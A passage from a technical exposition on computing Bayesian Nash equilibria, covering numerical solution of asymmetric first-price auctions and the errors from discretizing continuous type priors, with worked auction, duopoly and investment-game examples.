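for some constant $c$. The condition at the bottom makes $c$ zero. At the top, $1\cdot2=3\bar b$, so the top bid is 2/3. Kaplan and Zamir credit the full solution to Griesmer, Levitan and Shubik (1967):

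$$\phi_1(b)=\frac{2b}{1+0.75b^2},\qquad \phi_2(b)=\frac{2b}{1-0.75b^2}.$$

At a value of 1, bidder 1 bids 0.667 and bidder 2 bids 0.43. Bidder 1 bids closer to its value because it faces the stronger rival.

### Starting from the bottom

Integrating upwards from the known lower end can give a solution that is not an equilibrium. In the example, substituting straight lines $\phi_i=l_ib$ into the equations gives $l_1=l_2=2$, so $\phi_1=\phi_2=2b$ satisfies both equations at every bid. Each bidder then bids half their value, as if the priors were the same, so bidder 1's bids stop at 0.5 while bidder 2's go up to 1. A bidder 2 with value 2 pays 1 for an item that a bid of 0.5 would have won for certain, a utility loss of 0.5.

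The equations have many more solutions that start from zero. For any number $a$, the pair $2b/(1+ab^2)$ and $2b/(1-ab^2)$ satisfies them, and all these curves have slope 2 at zero. The correct solution has $a=0.75$ and the straight line has $a=0$. At a bid of 0.01, the correct $\phi_1$ is 0.0199985 and the line gives 0.02. Nothing in the equations moves a solver off the line if it starts at zero with slope 2.

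Marshall, Meurer and colleagues (1994), in *Numerical Analysis of Asymmetric First Price Auctions*, ran into this problem when they studied collusion. In their model, $n$ people have values uniform on $[0,1]$, and $k_1$ of them form a coalition that submits one bid based on its highest value. The other $k_2$ either form a second coalition or bid separately. With two coalitions, the inverse bid functions have slopes $1+1/k_2$ and $1+1/k_1$ at zero, and every forward solution they computed stayed on straight lines with those slopes. They call this a "nuisance" solution and recommend integrating backward from the top.

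### Backward shooting

In *backward shooting*, the program turns the unknown top bid into a guess and uses the bottom to test it:

1. Guess a top bid $t$ and set each inverse bid function to that bidder's highest value there.
2. Integrate the equations down towards zero.
3. Compare the result with the condition at the bottom.
4. Raise or lower $t$ and repeat until the condition holds closely enough.

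The search is easy because increasing $t$ always moves the solutions in the same direction. *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auction with Discrete Value Distributions* (2019) describes it as a binary search, which halves the range of possible top bids after each run.

In the uniform example, the exact formulas show what each guess does. Starting at $t$ with values 1 and 2 makes the constant $c=2-3t$, and the relation between the two functions becomes

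$$(\phi_1-b)(\phi_2-b)=b^2+2-3t.$$

If $t$ is too low, the right side is still positive at $b=0$, so the values are still positive when the bid reaches zero. If $t$ is too high, the right side reaches zero at a positive bid $m=\sqrt{3t-2}$. Both profit margins vanish there, and the slopes become infinite because the margins are in their denominators.

| Guessed top bid | Lowest bid reached | $\phi_1$ there | $\phi_2$ there |
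|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.142 |
| 0.6666 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6667 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Rounding a top bid of 2/3 to four decimals is enough to stop the integration at a bid of 0.01, and two more correct decimals would move the stopping point only one decimal closer to zero. Marshall and colleagues found that their solutions diverged towards minus infinity near zero whenever the guess for the top bid was too high. The program can use this divergence to decide which way to adjust the guess, but it can't refine the guess in the usual way, by interpolating between the results of a high guess and a low one.

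The wrong guess has little effect on the rest of the solution. At a bid of 0.4, the curve from the guess of 0.67 gives $\phi_1=0.706$, against the correct 0.714. By Kaplan and Zamir's formulas, this curve is also the exact equilibrium of the same auction with a minimum bid of $m=0.1$. If both bidders follow it in the original auction, and bid their full value when that is below 0.1, the largest utility loss (the interim ε) is $m^2/4=0.0025$, for a bidder 2 with value 0.1 who could have bid 0.05. This is smaller than the error in the top bid, even though the integration appeared to fail.

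### Keeping the integration stable near zero

Marshall and colleagues integrate the ratio $\phi_i(b)/b$ instead of $\phi_i(b)$. In their two-coalition auctions, this ratio equals $1/t$ at the highest bid, $t$, and approaches the known slope of $\phi_i$ as $b$ approaches zero. They divide the range of bids into 10,000 equal steps and approximate each ratio within a step by a fifth-order Taylor polynomial. They find the coefficients by substituting the series into the differential equations and matching powers, which avoids the errors that come from estimating high-order derivatives numerically.

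Even so, the ratios start to diverge close to zero, and more strongly when the coalitions are large. Before they diverge, they come very close to the limiting slopes. The program therefore records their distance from these slopes at each step, chooses the top bid that brings them closest, and uses the straight lines below the point where they are closest. The straight-line solution made forward integration fail, but it is a good approximation near zero, the only place where the program uses it.

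One run took about five seconds on a 1990s workstation, and 10 to 20 runs gave the top bid to between six and eight digits. For two coalitions, Marshall and colleagues also derived an exact formula for the top bid, which matches their numerical result to eight digits (0.70769174 for three bidders against two). Before deriving the formula, they had recognised the exact value 37/64 in the program's output for a coalition of two against a single bidder. No formula exists when the outsiders bid separately, but the program for that case gives 0.80000000 when nobody colludes, which matches the symmetric result for five bidders.

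There was no formula for comparing how collusion affects first-price and second-price auctions, but these solutions made the comparison possible. If four of the five bidders collude, the seller's expected revenue is 0.506 in a first-price auction and 0.467 in a second-price one. Marshall and colleagues took this and similar cases as evidence that first-price auctions suffer less from collusion.

### Why a better solver does not help

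Fibich and Gavish (2011), in *Numerical simulations of asymmetric first-price auctions*, show that the instability is inherent in backward shooting, so no change in the numerical method for the backward integration removes it. The instability worsens as the number of bidders grows.

The symmetric auction shows why. With $n$ bidders whose values are uniform on $[0,1]$, the first-order condition has the general solution

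$$\beta(v)=\frac{n-1}{n}\,v+\frac{C}{v^{\,n-1}}.$$

The equilibrium has $C=0$. If the solver starts from a top bid that is too high by $C$, its solution includes the second term, which grows without limit as $v$ falls. A rounding error partway down has the same effect, because it moves the solver onto a neighbouring curve with a different $C$. A more accurate solver makes $C$ smaller but can't change the power of $v$.

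If the top bid is too high by one millionth, the integration fails when the computed bid reaches the bidder's full value, which happens at a value of 0.0014 with two bidders and 0.32 with ten. With a hundred bidders, even an error of $10^{-16}$, about the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, makes it fail at 0.72. So the difficulty does not depend on asymmetry. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) also notes that backward shooting is unstable in the symmetric case.

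The affected bidders rarely win. With ten bidders, a bidder with a value of 0.32 wins about three times in 100,000, so errors in their bids hardly change anyone's expected payoff. The errors matter more to an analyst who needs the whole bid function, for instance to infer bidders' values from low bids.

### Fixing both ends at once

Fibich and Gavish replace shooting with a *boundary-value method*, which imposes the conditions at both ends throughout. As Hubbard and Kirkegaard describe it, the method transforms the equations to eliminate the unknown top bid, then improves a whole trial solution step by step. The transformed problem uses a *tying function* $\tau(v)$, the value at which bidder 1 bids the same as a bidder 2 with value $v$. The range of $v$ is known in advance, and $\tau(\bar v_2)=\bar v_1$ because the highest types tie.

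In the uniform example, let $\beta_2(v)$ be bidder 2's bid. Dividing one differential equation by the other and inverting the second gives

$$\frac{d\tau}{dv}=\frac{\tau}{v}\cdot\frac{\tau-\beta_2}{v-\beta_2},\qquad \frac{d\beta_2}{dv}=\frac{\tau-\beta_2}{v},\qquad 0<v\le2,\quad \tau(2)=1.$$

The second equation implies that $\beta_2(v)$ is the average of $\tau$ over values from 0 to $v$. This gives a simple iteration, which starts with a guess for $\tau$, averages it to get $\beta_2$, puts that into the first equation, solves for a new $\tau$ from $\tau(2)=1$, and repeats. While $\beta_2$ is held fixed, errors in $\tau$ shrink as the integration proceeds from 2 down to 0.

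The iteration starts from $\tau(v)=v/2$, and its successive estimates of $\tau(1)$ are 0.5, 0.716 and 0.750. The exact function, $v/\sqrt{1+0.75v^2}$, gives 0.756. The top bid is the average of $\tau$ over the whole range of $v$, so the method needs no guess for it. The first two estimates of the top bid are 0.5 and 0.644, and the exact value is 0.667.

Fibich and Gavish used their method on auctions with hundreds of bidders and on priors that cross several times, so that neither bidder is stronger throughout. *Procurements with Bidder Asymmetry in Cost and Risk-Aversion* (2021) adapts the method to auctions in which the lowest bid wins a contract. Subtracting a firm's cost from the highest possible cost turns it into a value. A standard form of risk aversion only multiplies the right-hand side of each firm's differential equation by a constant.

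A year later, Fibich and Gavish found a way to integrate upwards after all. Their *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions* (2012) treats the equations as a dynamical system in which a bid of zero is a *saddle point*, meaning that nearby paths approach it from some directions and leave it in others. When integrating downwards, towards the saddle, the slightest error makes the path veer away. Integrating upwards is stable if the path starts in one of the directions that lead away from zero. With $n$ different bidders there are $n-1$ such directions. For two types of bidder with power-law priors, of which the uniform is one, the method needs no shooting.

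In the uniform example, this is possible because multiplying all values and bids by the same number turns one solution into another. We can therefore follow any curve that bends away from the straight line in the right direction, such as the one with $a=1$, until $\phi_2$ is twice $\phi_1$. The bid there is 0.577 and $\phi_1=0.866$. Dividing all values and bids by 0.866 makes the highest values 1 and 2 and the top bid 0.667.

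A third approach, which Hubbard and Kirkegaard also use, writes each inverse bid function as a polynomial. The program chooses the coefficients and the top bid together to satisfy the differential equations as closely as possible on a grid of bids and the conditions at both ends exactly. In recent applied work on US timber auctions, *The Option Value of Contract Duration* (2024) approximates the inverse bid functions and recovers the unknown top bid at the same time.

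The textbook *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2015) says that no algorithm provably converges to the solution when bidders differ. *Numerical Solution of Asymmetric Auctions* has since proved convergence for its backward indifference derivation algorithm, which solves a sequence of games with finitely many bids. However, the proof assumes that the top bid is already known.

### Where the approach applies

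All these methods integrate along a single bid variable. They therefore require each bidder's type to be a single number and each strategy to be smooth and strictly increasing, so that every bid in the range comes from one type. If bidders value several items separately, types and bids are both lists of numbers, and there is no single variable to integrate along. If bids must be whole cents, the strategies are step functions and have no useful derivative.

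Values must normally be independent too. Otherwise a bidder's own value changes the odds of beating a given rival, and the winning probability no longer has the simple product form. Heymann and Mertikopoulos (*A heuristic for estimating Nash equilibria in first-price auctions with correlated values*) call this requirement the main limitation of existing methods for real applications.

The boundary conditions also change when the priors cover different ranges. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the other's on $[0.5,1.5]$. Kaplan and Zamir show that the lowest bid with any chance of winning is the midpoint of the two lower limits, here 0.25, so the second bidder bids 0.25 rather than 0.5 at a value of 0.5. If the second bidder's values start at 2 or more, that bidder always bids 1 and wins, so there are no differential equations to solve.

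With more than two bidders, those whose values have different upper limits may not share the same top bid. Suppose two billionaires and two art students bid for an old master. A billionaire can't safely lower a bid just because it exceeds anything the students would offer, since the other billionaire may bid in the same range. Hubbard and Kirkegaard, who give this example, call the split in top bids *bid bifurcation*.

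A small asymmetry is enough to make the top bids differ. Suppose there are three strong bidders and two weak ones, all with uniform values starting at zero. Once the strong bidders' highest possible value is more than 8.11% above the weak bidders', their top bid is higher too. If the highest values are 1 and 0.75, the weak bidders bid at most 0.628, and only the strong bidders bid above that, up to 0.724.

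The split seems to add unknowns, since the program must find two top bids and also the strong bidders' value at the point where the weak ones drop out. Hubbard and Kirkegaard show that one number still suffices. If the top bids differ, the weak bidders' inverse bid function must be flat at their top bid $\bar b_w$. With $k$ strong bidders and weak values up to $\bar v_w$, this fixes the strong bidders' value there at

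$$\frac{k\,\bar v_w-\bar b_w}{k-1}.$$

Above that point, the strong bidders' auction is symmetric and has an explicit solution.

Hubbard and Kirkegaard also solved this example with the usual condition that all five bidders share one top bid. The program still produced a pair of curves, but the curves implied that the strong bidders shade their bids more when two extra rivals join, and that a first-price auction raises less than half as much as a second-price one. With the correct conditions, the first-price auction raises slightly more. In *Using Economic Theory to Guide Numerical Analysis*, Hubbard, Kirkegaard and Paarsch (2013) suggest a quick check for errors in numerical solutions by plotting the bidders' expected payoffs relative to each other and comparing the plot with properties that theory guarantees.

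## Replacing the continuous prior with a finite one

The differential equations in the previous section need types that are single numbers and independent of each other. A cruder method applies to almost any Bayesian game. It replaces the continuous prior with a finite one, so that a strategy becomes a list of actions:

1. Divide each player's types into cells and choose one type to represent each cell.
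2. Compute the probability of every combination of cells.
3. Solve the finite game in which the representatives are the only types.
4. Extend the solution to all types, usually by having every type act as its cell's representative does.

The cells of the type space can have equal widths or equal probabilities, or the program can draw the representative types at random from the prior. *Optimal quantisation* places a fixed number of representatives to minimise the average distance between a type and its nearest representative. Computing the probabilities takes much more computation when players' types depend on each other, because each combination of cells needs its own probability, and five players with 100 cells each have ten billion combinations.

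### A duopoly

Suppose two firms sell the same good, and each chooses its output without seeing the other's (a *Cournot duopoly*). The price is 2 minus total output. Each firm's cost per unit, $c$, is private and uniform on $[0,1]$. If the rival produces $\bar q$ on average, a firm that produces $q$ expects a profit of $q(2-c-\bar q-q)$, which is largest at $q=(2-c-\bar q)/2$. Averaging this over costs gives $\bar q=(1.5-\bar q)/2$, so $\bar q=0.5$ and each firm produces $0.75-c/2$.

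We can divide the costs into ten cells of equal width and represent each cell by its lowest cost. The average cost then falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and average output in the finite game is $(2-0.45)/3\approx0.517$. Each firm overestimates its rival's average output, so a firm whose cost is on the grid produces $0.742-c/2$, about 0.008 too little. Using midpoints instead keeps the average cost at 0.5, and the finite game then gives exactly the right output at each midpoint.

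The extension to all costs brings in a separate error. Profit is a parabola in $q$, so a firm that misses its best output by $x$ loses $x^2$. If all firms in a cell produce the same amount, those far from the representative lose the most. The program can do better by computing each firm's best response to the rival's step function and using that as the strategy:

| Cost that represents each cell | Output at that cost | Largest loss if the whole cell acts alike | Largest loss after one best response |
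|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $0.742-c/2$ | 0.0025 | 0.00016 |
| Midpoint | $0.750-c/2$ | 0.0006 | 0 |
| Highest | $0.758-c/2$ | 0.0025 | 0.00016 |

Expected profit in equilibrium is about 0.27, so the largest of these losses is below 1% of it. The midpoints are exact because a firm's best output is linear in its own cost and depends on the rival only through the rival's average output. With a non-uniform prior, the exact representative would be the average cost within each cell. If the demand function were curved, no representative would generally be exact.

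### What a cell hides

The duopoly is easy partly because its types are independent. Suppose that types are independent, that a player's payoff doesn't depend on the rivals' types, and that for any fixed actions a change of $w$ in a player's own type changes the payoff by at most $Lw$. Such a payoff is *Lipschitz* in the type, with constant $L$. Let type $v$ copy the action that its representative $r$, at most $w$ away, takes in the finite game's equilibrium. Each representative has the probability of its cell, so the rivals' actions have the same distribution in both games, and the copied action is a best response for $r$. For $v$, the copied action may be worth up to $Lw$ less than for $r$, and some other action up to $Lw$ more, so the utility loss of $v$ is at most $2Lw$.

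This argument holds even when payoffs are discontinuous in the actions, so it covers auctions. In a first-price auction with independent values on $[0,1]$, $L=1$. With $K$ equal cells represented by their midpoints, every value is within $1/(2K)$ of its representative, so the interim ε in the original game is at most $1/K$.

The finite game, however, usually has only equilibria in which bidders randomise. Take two bidders and two cells, so that each value is 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. A bidder with value 0.25 bids 0.25. A bidder with value 0.75 who bids just above 0.25 wins half the time and expects 0.25, so every other bid that this type uses must also yield 0.25. If $H(b)$ is the probability that the high type bids at most $b$, this requires

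$$(0.75-b)\,\frac{1+H(b)}{2}=0.25,$$

and the bids spread from 0.25 up to 0.5. In the original game, the program can sort these random bids so that higher values within the upper cell make higher bids, which gives $b=0.75-0.25/v$ for values above 0.5. The rival faces the same distribution of bids as before. A value of 0.75 then bids 0.417, against 0.375 in the exact equilibrium, which is not bad for two cells.

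If types are dependent, a player's beliefs about rivals also differ between $v$ and $r$. If the probabilities of any event under these two beliefs differ by at most $\tau$, and payoffs span a range of $M$, the bound becomes $2(Lw+M\tau)$. A fine grid makes $w$ small, but $\tau$ depends on how quickly beliefs change with type.

### An investment game with noisy signals

Beliefs change quickly in *global games*, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. In a version that Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later studied, two players each decide whether to invest in a project whose quality $\theta$ neither knows. A player who invests gets $\theta$ if the other also invests and $\theta-1$ if not, and a player who stays out gets 0. If both knew $\theta$ exactly, and it lay between 0 and 1, both investing would be an equilibrium, and so would both staying out.

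Let $\theta$ be uniform on $[-1,2]$, and let each player see a private signal equal to $\theta$ plus independent noise, uniform between −0.03 and 0.03. Away from the ends of the range, a player with signal $x$ expects $\theta$ to be $x$ and thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower. Players with negative signals stay out whatever the other does. If nobody invests below some signal $k$, a player with signal $k$ expects at most $k-1/2$ from investing. This is negative for any $k$ below 1/2, so players with signals slightly above $k$ must stay out too, and the argument repeats until $k$ reaches 1/2. The same argument, starting from high signals, shows that everyone with a signal above 1/2 invests, so the only equilibrium is to switch at 1/2.

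Dividing the signals into cells of width 0.1 gives a finite game. If one player's signal is in a given cell, the other's is in the same cell with probability 0.8 and in each neighbouring cell with probability 0.1. If both players switch to investing at 0.1, a player in the cell from 0.1 to 0.2 expects to gain $0.15-0.1=0.05$ by investing, where 0.15 is the average signal in the cell and 0.1 is the probability of investing alone. A player in the cell below would expect $0.05-0.9=-0.85$, and so does not invest. Switching at 0.1 is therefore an exact equilibrium of the finite game, and so is switching at any other cell boundary up to 0.9.

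If cells have width $w$ and the other player's signal falls in one's own cell with probability $s$, a switch at boundary $t$ is an equilibrium whenever $|t-\tfrac12|\le (s+w)/2$.

| Cell width | Chance that the other's signal is in the same cell | Lowest and highest switch | Number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.1 and 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 30% | 0.36 and 0.64 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 16% | 0.42 and 0.58 | 17 |
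| 0.001 | 1.7% | 0.492 and 0.508 | 17 |

The finer grids still have several equilibria, but their switch points are close to 1/2. The program needs about 2,700 cells to guarantee a switch point within 0.01 of the correct one, and would need about 25,000 with a tenth of the noise. The coarsest grid also has equilibria with more than one switch. Players in each of the six cells between 0.2 and 0.8 can either invest or stay out, whatever players in neighbouring cells do, so there are at least 64 equilibria.

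A program that starts with everyone investing and has the players take turns responding stops at a cutoff of 0.1 on the coarsest grid. In the original game, a player with a signal of exactly 0.1 who follows this strategy has an even chance of investing alone and loses 0.4 on average, so the interim ε is 0.4. Only players with signals between 0.1 and 0.13 lose anything. These are about 1% of all signals, so the ex ante ε is below 0.002. The average payoff is around 0.6, so an ex ante test would accept this strategy even though its cutoff is far from the right one.

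### Convergence without a rate

The table suggests that the error vanishes as the cells shrink. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Convergence of Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Infinite Bayesian Games under Discretization*, prove a result of this kind for games with finitely many actions. They assume that payoffs and the joint type density are continuous in types, and that every type has positive density.

They place $n$ equally spaced points on $[0,1]$, treat all combinations of points as equally likely, and weight the payoffs at each combination by its density. For each action, they record the total probability with which types up to $\theta$ choose it. These totals never fall as $\theta$ rises, so, as in Athey's proof, a subsequence converges when $n$ grows. If the limit were not an equilibrium, some player could gain by deviating from it. By continuity, that player could also gain on a fine enough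 grid, which is impossible because the players are in equilibrium there.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Huang and Zhu point out that it guarantees nothing about any particular grid. Their algorithm therefore solves the game on finer and finer grids, tests each solution in the original game, and stops when the ex ante ε is below a chosen tolerance. It must eventually stop, because if ε stayed above the tolerance on infinitely many grids, some of those solutions would still converge to an equilibrium, where ε is zero.

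The method's stopping point depends on the tolerance. In the investment game, a tolerance of 0.01 would accept a switch at 0.1. Restricting signals to grid points also distorts beliefs more than grouping them into cells does. The two players' signals never differ by more than 0.06, so if the grid points are 0.1 apart, each player knows the other's signal exactly and neither has private information.

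Gimbert, Mathieu and Mauras (2021), in *Constrained school choice with incomplete information*, prove convergence in a game whose payoffs are discontinuous in the types. Each student has a type made up of grades and tastes, and may apply to a limited number of schools. A standard matching procedure then assigns places according to the schools' scores. Payoffs jump where a slightly higher score wins a student a place.

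Gimbert and colleagues draw types at random from the prior, solve the game in which only those types exist, and let the number of draws grow. They warn that even if the strategies converge as functions from types to actions, the limit may not be an equilibrium. In the duopoly, for example, suppose each firm produces $0.75-c/2$ if its cost $c$ is one of the grid's midpoints and nothing otherwise. These strategies form an equilibrium of every finite game, because only midpoints occur there. But the midpoints have probability zero under the continuous prior, so the strategies prescribe zero output almost everywhere, and so does their limit, which is not an equilibrium of the continuous game.

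Distributional strategies avoid this problem because they record types and actions together. On the grid, all the probability lies on pairs of midpoints and correct outputs, and these pairs converge to the correct line. Gimbert and colleagues prove that a limit of symmetric equilibria in this sense is an equilibrium of the original game under three conditions:

- No single type has positive probability.
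- The schools' scores and the students' values are continuous in the type, except on a set of types with probability zero.
- Two students almost never receive the same score.

A limit of ex ante ε-equilibria is also an ex ante ε-equilibrium. When all schools rank students the same way, the finite game is easy to solve by starting with the top-ranked student and working down, because a student's chances depend only on higher-ranked students. An approximate version of this algorithm handled 50 students and 98 million sampled types in about a minute. If the limiting strategy is random, the program estimates it at a given type by averaging the actions of nearby sampled types. Gimbert and colleagues leave open whether the continuous game has a unique equilibrium whenever the finite games do.

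### Bounds on the error

With an explicit error bound, a programmer can choose a fine enough grid in advance. Zhang, Qin and Chen, in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Multi-Agent Incomplete-Information Aggregative Games*, derive such a bound for games in which each player's cost depends on its own action and type and on the average action of all players. Their leading example is a Cournot market in which each firm privately knows the price of its raw materials. To discretize the game, they divide the types into cells of equal probability, represent each cell by its highest type, and extend the solution as a step function. The result is an ex ante ε-equilibrium, with ε at most a constant times the width of the widest cell.

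The constant is $MK\mu+2L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the cost in the player's own type, $M$ bounds the cost, $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the joint density and $\mu$ is the volume of the type space. The theorem also requires costs to be strictly convex in a player's own action. The proof wrongly infers from the absence of types with positive probability that the density is Lipschitz. The density $1/(2\sqrt c)$ on $[0,1]$, for example, gives no single type positive probability but is unbounded near zero, so it is not Lipschitz. The proof therefore supports the bound only for priors with a Lipschitz density.

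In the duopoly above, with outputs limited to $[0,1]$, the density is constant and $L=1$, so ten cells give a bound of 0.2 on ε. The true average loss is 0.0008, about 240 times smaller. The bound shrinks in proportion to the cell width, but the actual loss shrinks with its square because profit is flat near the best output. Equal-probability cells can also differ greatly in width. If costs have density $2c$, the first of ten cells runs from 0 to 0.32, and narrowing it to 0.1 takes 100 cells.

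Zhang, Chen and Hong (2022), in *Distributed algorithm for continuous-type Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Subnetwork Zero-sum Games*, also bound the distance from the grid's strategies to the equilibrium, which ε does not measure, for two-sided games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let $C(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ be side 1's expected cost, which side 2 receives. Write $\sigma^*$ for the equilibrium and $\tilde\sigma$ for the strategies from the grid, which form an ex ante ε-equilibrium. Then

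$$C(\tilde\sigma_1,\sigma_2^*)-\varepsilon\;\le\; C(\tilde\sigma_1,\tilde\sigma_2)\;\le\; C(\sigma_1^*,\tilde\sigma_2)+\varepsilon\;\le\; C(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)+\varepsilon.$$

The first two steps hold because neither side can gain more than ε by switching to its equilibrium strategy, and the last holds because $\sigma_2^*$ is side 2's best response to $\sigma_1^*$. So against $\sigma_2^*$, side 1's cost is at most $2\varepsilon$ higher with $\tilde\sigma_1$ than with $\sigma_1^*$. Costs are *strongly convex* if a strategy at mean squared distance $D$ from the optimum costs at least $\mu D/2$ more, where $\mu$ now denotes the degree of convexity. In that case, the mean squared distance between $\tilde\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_1^*$ is at most $4\varepsilon/\mu$.

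The distance therefore shrinks only with the square root of the cell width. The last step relies on the game being zero-sum, and Zhang and colleagues note that their distance bound does not carry over to general games. It fails badly in the investment game, where players gain from coordinating. The ex ante ε there is below 0.002, yet the switch is 0.4 away from the correct one.

*Profit Reallocation Mechanisms in Tree-based Data Trading* (Ma, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that holds for every type, not just on average. In the market it studies, a buyer of data can refine it and resell it to several others, so the trades from one source form a tree. The paper examines rules that pass part of each payment back to earlier sellers. Each player sees a price, decides whether to buy, and then sets prices for its own buyers. A player's value for the data depends only on the value of the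 player who sold it.

With $S$ possible values per player, the algorithm finds an exact equilibrium by working from the last buyers back to the source. A seller needs to consider only prices equal to the most some buyer would pay, because slightly raising a price between two of these loses no customers. The running time grows with $S^4$, so doubling the number of values makes it 16 times as long.

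For continuous values, Ma and colleagues put the values on a grid, solve that game exactly, and prove that the result is an approximate equilibrium of the original. Every type of every seller chooses a price within a tolerance ε of the best one, and every buyer's maximum price is equally close to what the purchase is worth. (The tolerance grows in proportion for purchases worth more than 1.) The computing time is polynomial in the number of players, $1/\varepsilon$, the range of values and a constant $K_0$ that limits how fast beliefs change:

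$$|\log f(v\mid a)-\log f(v\mid b)|\le K_0\,|a-b|.$$

Here $f(v\mid a)$ is the density of a buyer's value when the seller's value is $a$. If $K_0=1$, two sellers whose values differ by 0.1 hold beliefs whose densities differ by at most about 10.5% at any point. If values are independent, $K_0=0$. In the investment game no finite $K_0$ works, because a player with one signal gives positive density to signals that a player with a different signal rules out. If the noise were normal, $K_0$ would be finite but would grow roughly like one over the noise variance.

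*Incentivizing Data Trading via Profit Reallocation* (Ma, Xin and colleagues, 2026) imposes the same type of condition in a simpler market, where each player resells to at most one other. It uses the equilibria to compare rules and reports that passing profits back raised the number of trades in simulated markets by 120%.

### Drawing types at random

Random draws are easier to program than a good grid but less accurate in one dimension. With a uniform prior on $[0,1]$ and ten equally weighted midpoints, the prior's probability has to move an average distance of 0.025 to reach the points. With ten random draws the average distance is about 0.1, and it takes about 160 draws to match the midpoints.

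Random sampling compares better with a grid when types have several dimensions. For a bidder with separate values for six items, ten cells per dimension makes a million cells, whereas the error in an average over random draws shrinks at the same rate as draws are added, whatever the number of dimensions. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2018), in *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games*, therefore recommend optimal quantisation for types with few dimensions and random sampling for types with many.

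Sampling pairs of types can give the wrong equilibrium. Suppose the program draws 10,000 pairs of costs for the duopoly and treats each pair as equally likely. With continuous costs, no value occurs twice, so a firm that sees its own cost can identify the pair and so knows its rival's cost. The equilibrium is then the one for public costs, in which firm 1 produces $(2-2c_1+c_2)/3$. A firm with a cost of 0.3 produces 0.47 if the rival's cost in that pair is 0 and 0.77 if it is 0.9, but the correct output is 0.6 whatever the rival's cost. Drawing more pairs doesn't help. The simplest remedy for independent types is to sample each player's types separately and allow every combination, so that a firm's own cost no longer reveals its rival's.

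Guo and colleagues sample whole combinations of types, but they restrict strategies to polynomials of a fixed degree in the player's type. In the duopoly, a linear strategy has only two coefficients, too few to encode the rival's cost in each of 10,000 pairs. As the sample grows, the best one approaches $0.75-c/2$. They prove that limits of such solutions as the sample grows are equilibria of the game in which players may use only polynomials of that degree. They also prove that if these polynomial equilibria converge as the degree rises, they converge to an equilibrium of the original game.

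Their bound on the distance between the sampled and unsampled polynomial equilibria rests on two assumptions that contradict each other. The first is that the players' summed payoff falls by at least $\alpha d^{\nu}$, with $\nu$ between 0 and 1, when the coefficients move a distance $d$ from equilibrium. The second is that payoffs are Lipschitz, so they can fall by at most a constant times $d$, which is less than $\alpha d^{\nu}$ when $d$ is small. In the duopoly the loss is proportional to $d^2$, which also violates the first assumption. The result that the error probability falls exponentially with the sample size relies on that assumption too, so the theorem supports convergence but not the stated rates.

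### When a finer grid gives a worse strategy

A finer grid can give a worse answer, even when the approximation converges in the limit. Suppose we divide the signals in the investment game into two cells, below and above 1/2. The average quality is −0.25 in the lower cell, so players there stay out whatever the other does. In the upper cell it is 1.25, so players there invest even if they expect to be alone. The only equilibrium of this two-cell game is to switch at 1/2, which is also the correct answer for the continuous game. Splitting the two cells into about thirty cells of width 0.1 adds an equilibrium with a switch at 0.1, and the interim ε can rise from 0 to 0.4.

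Poker researchers had found the same problem in programs that group similar hands into cells, a step called *abstraction*, and solve the smaller game. In a 2009 paper on *abstraction pathologies*, Kevin Waugh and colleagues reported that in a small poker game, a finer grouping sometimes produced a strategy that lost more to an opponent who played the best response.

In a two-player zero-sum game, refining the grid can lower the payoff a strategy guarantees if the program coarsens both players' types, because the program then optimises against a restricted opponent and may exploit weaknesses that the real opponent doesn't have. If the program coarsens only one player's types and leaves the opponent unrestricted, refining that player's cells adds strategies to choose from, so the payoff the player can guarantee never falls. A strategy that seems to settle down as the grid gets finer is therefore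 only weak evidence that it is accurate, and it should be judged by its utility loss in the original game.

### When the prior itself is wrong

A grid and a prior estimated from data both approximate the true prior. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most $\delta$ between the two priors, and payoffs span a range of $M$. Switching priors then changes the expected payoff of any set of strategies by at most $M\delta$, so an exact equilibrium under the estimated prior is an ex ante ε-equilibrium under the true one, with $\varepsilon=2M\delta$. This result also holds for dependent types, but it bounds a player's gain from deviating only on average over types, not for each type. It doesn't cover a grid directly, because a grid puts all its probability on points that have zero probability under a continuous prior. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof for aggregative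 games by spreading each cell's probability evenly over the cell.

A stronger result holds for monotone strategies in first-price auctions with independent values on $[0,1]$. Against a rival who uses an increasing strategy, a bid's chance of winning depends on the prior only through its distribution function. Suppose the estimated function $\hat F$ differs from the true $F$ by at most $\delta$ at every point. With two bidders, the expected payoff from any bid between 0 and the bidder's value is then off by at most $\delta$, so a monotone equilibrium computed from $\hat F$ has an interim ε of at most $2\delta$ in the true game. With $n$ bidders who share the same prior, the bound is $2(n-1)\delta$.

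For example, suppose two bidders each bid half their value because they believe values are uniform, while the true distribution function is $v^2$. The two distribution functions differ by up to 0.25, so the bound on ε is 0.5. The most a bidder actually loses is 0.044, at a value of about 0.82, where the best bid is 0.5 and the bidder bids 0.41.

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality converts this bound into a sample size. With $m$ independent observations of bidders' values, the observed distribution function is within $1.36/\sqrt m$ of the true one everywhere, with probability at least 95%. Smoothing out its jumps, so that the strategies can be increasing, adds at most $1/m$. Ten thousand observations therefore guarantee an interim ε of about 0.027 with two bidders. Guaranteeing 0.01 takes about 74,000 observations with two bidders and six million with ten. These numbers are pessimistic,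 as the example suggests, but they require no assumption about the shape of the prior.

No comparable result holds when types depend on each other, because the rivals' distribution must then be estimated separately for each type. An analyst of the investment game might ignore the noise and assume that both players see $\theta$ exactly. This moves each signal by at most 0.03, and observed signals would look almost the same under either prior. Yet any switch point between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium in the analyst's model, whereas the only one in the true game is 1/2.

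## Finite actions with continuous types

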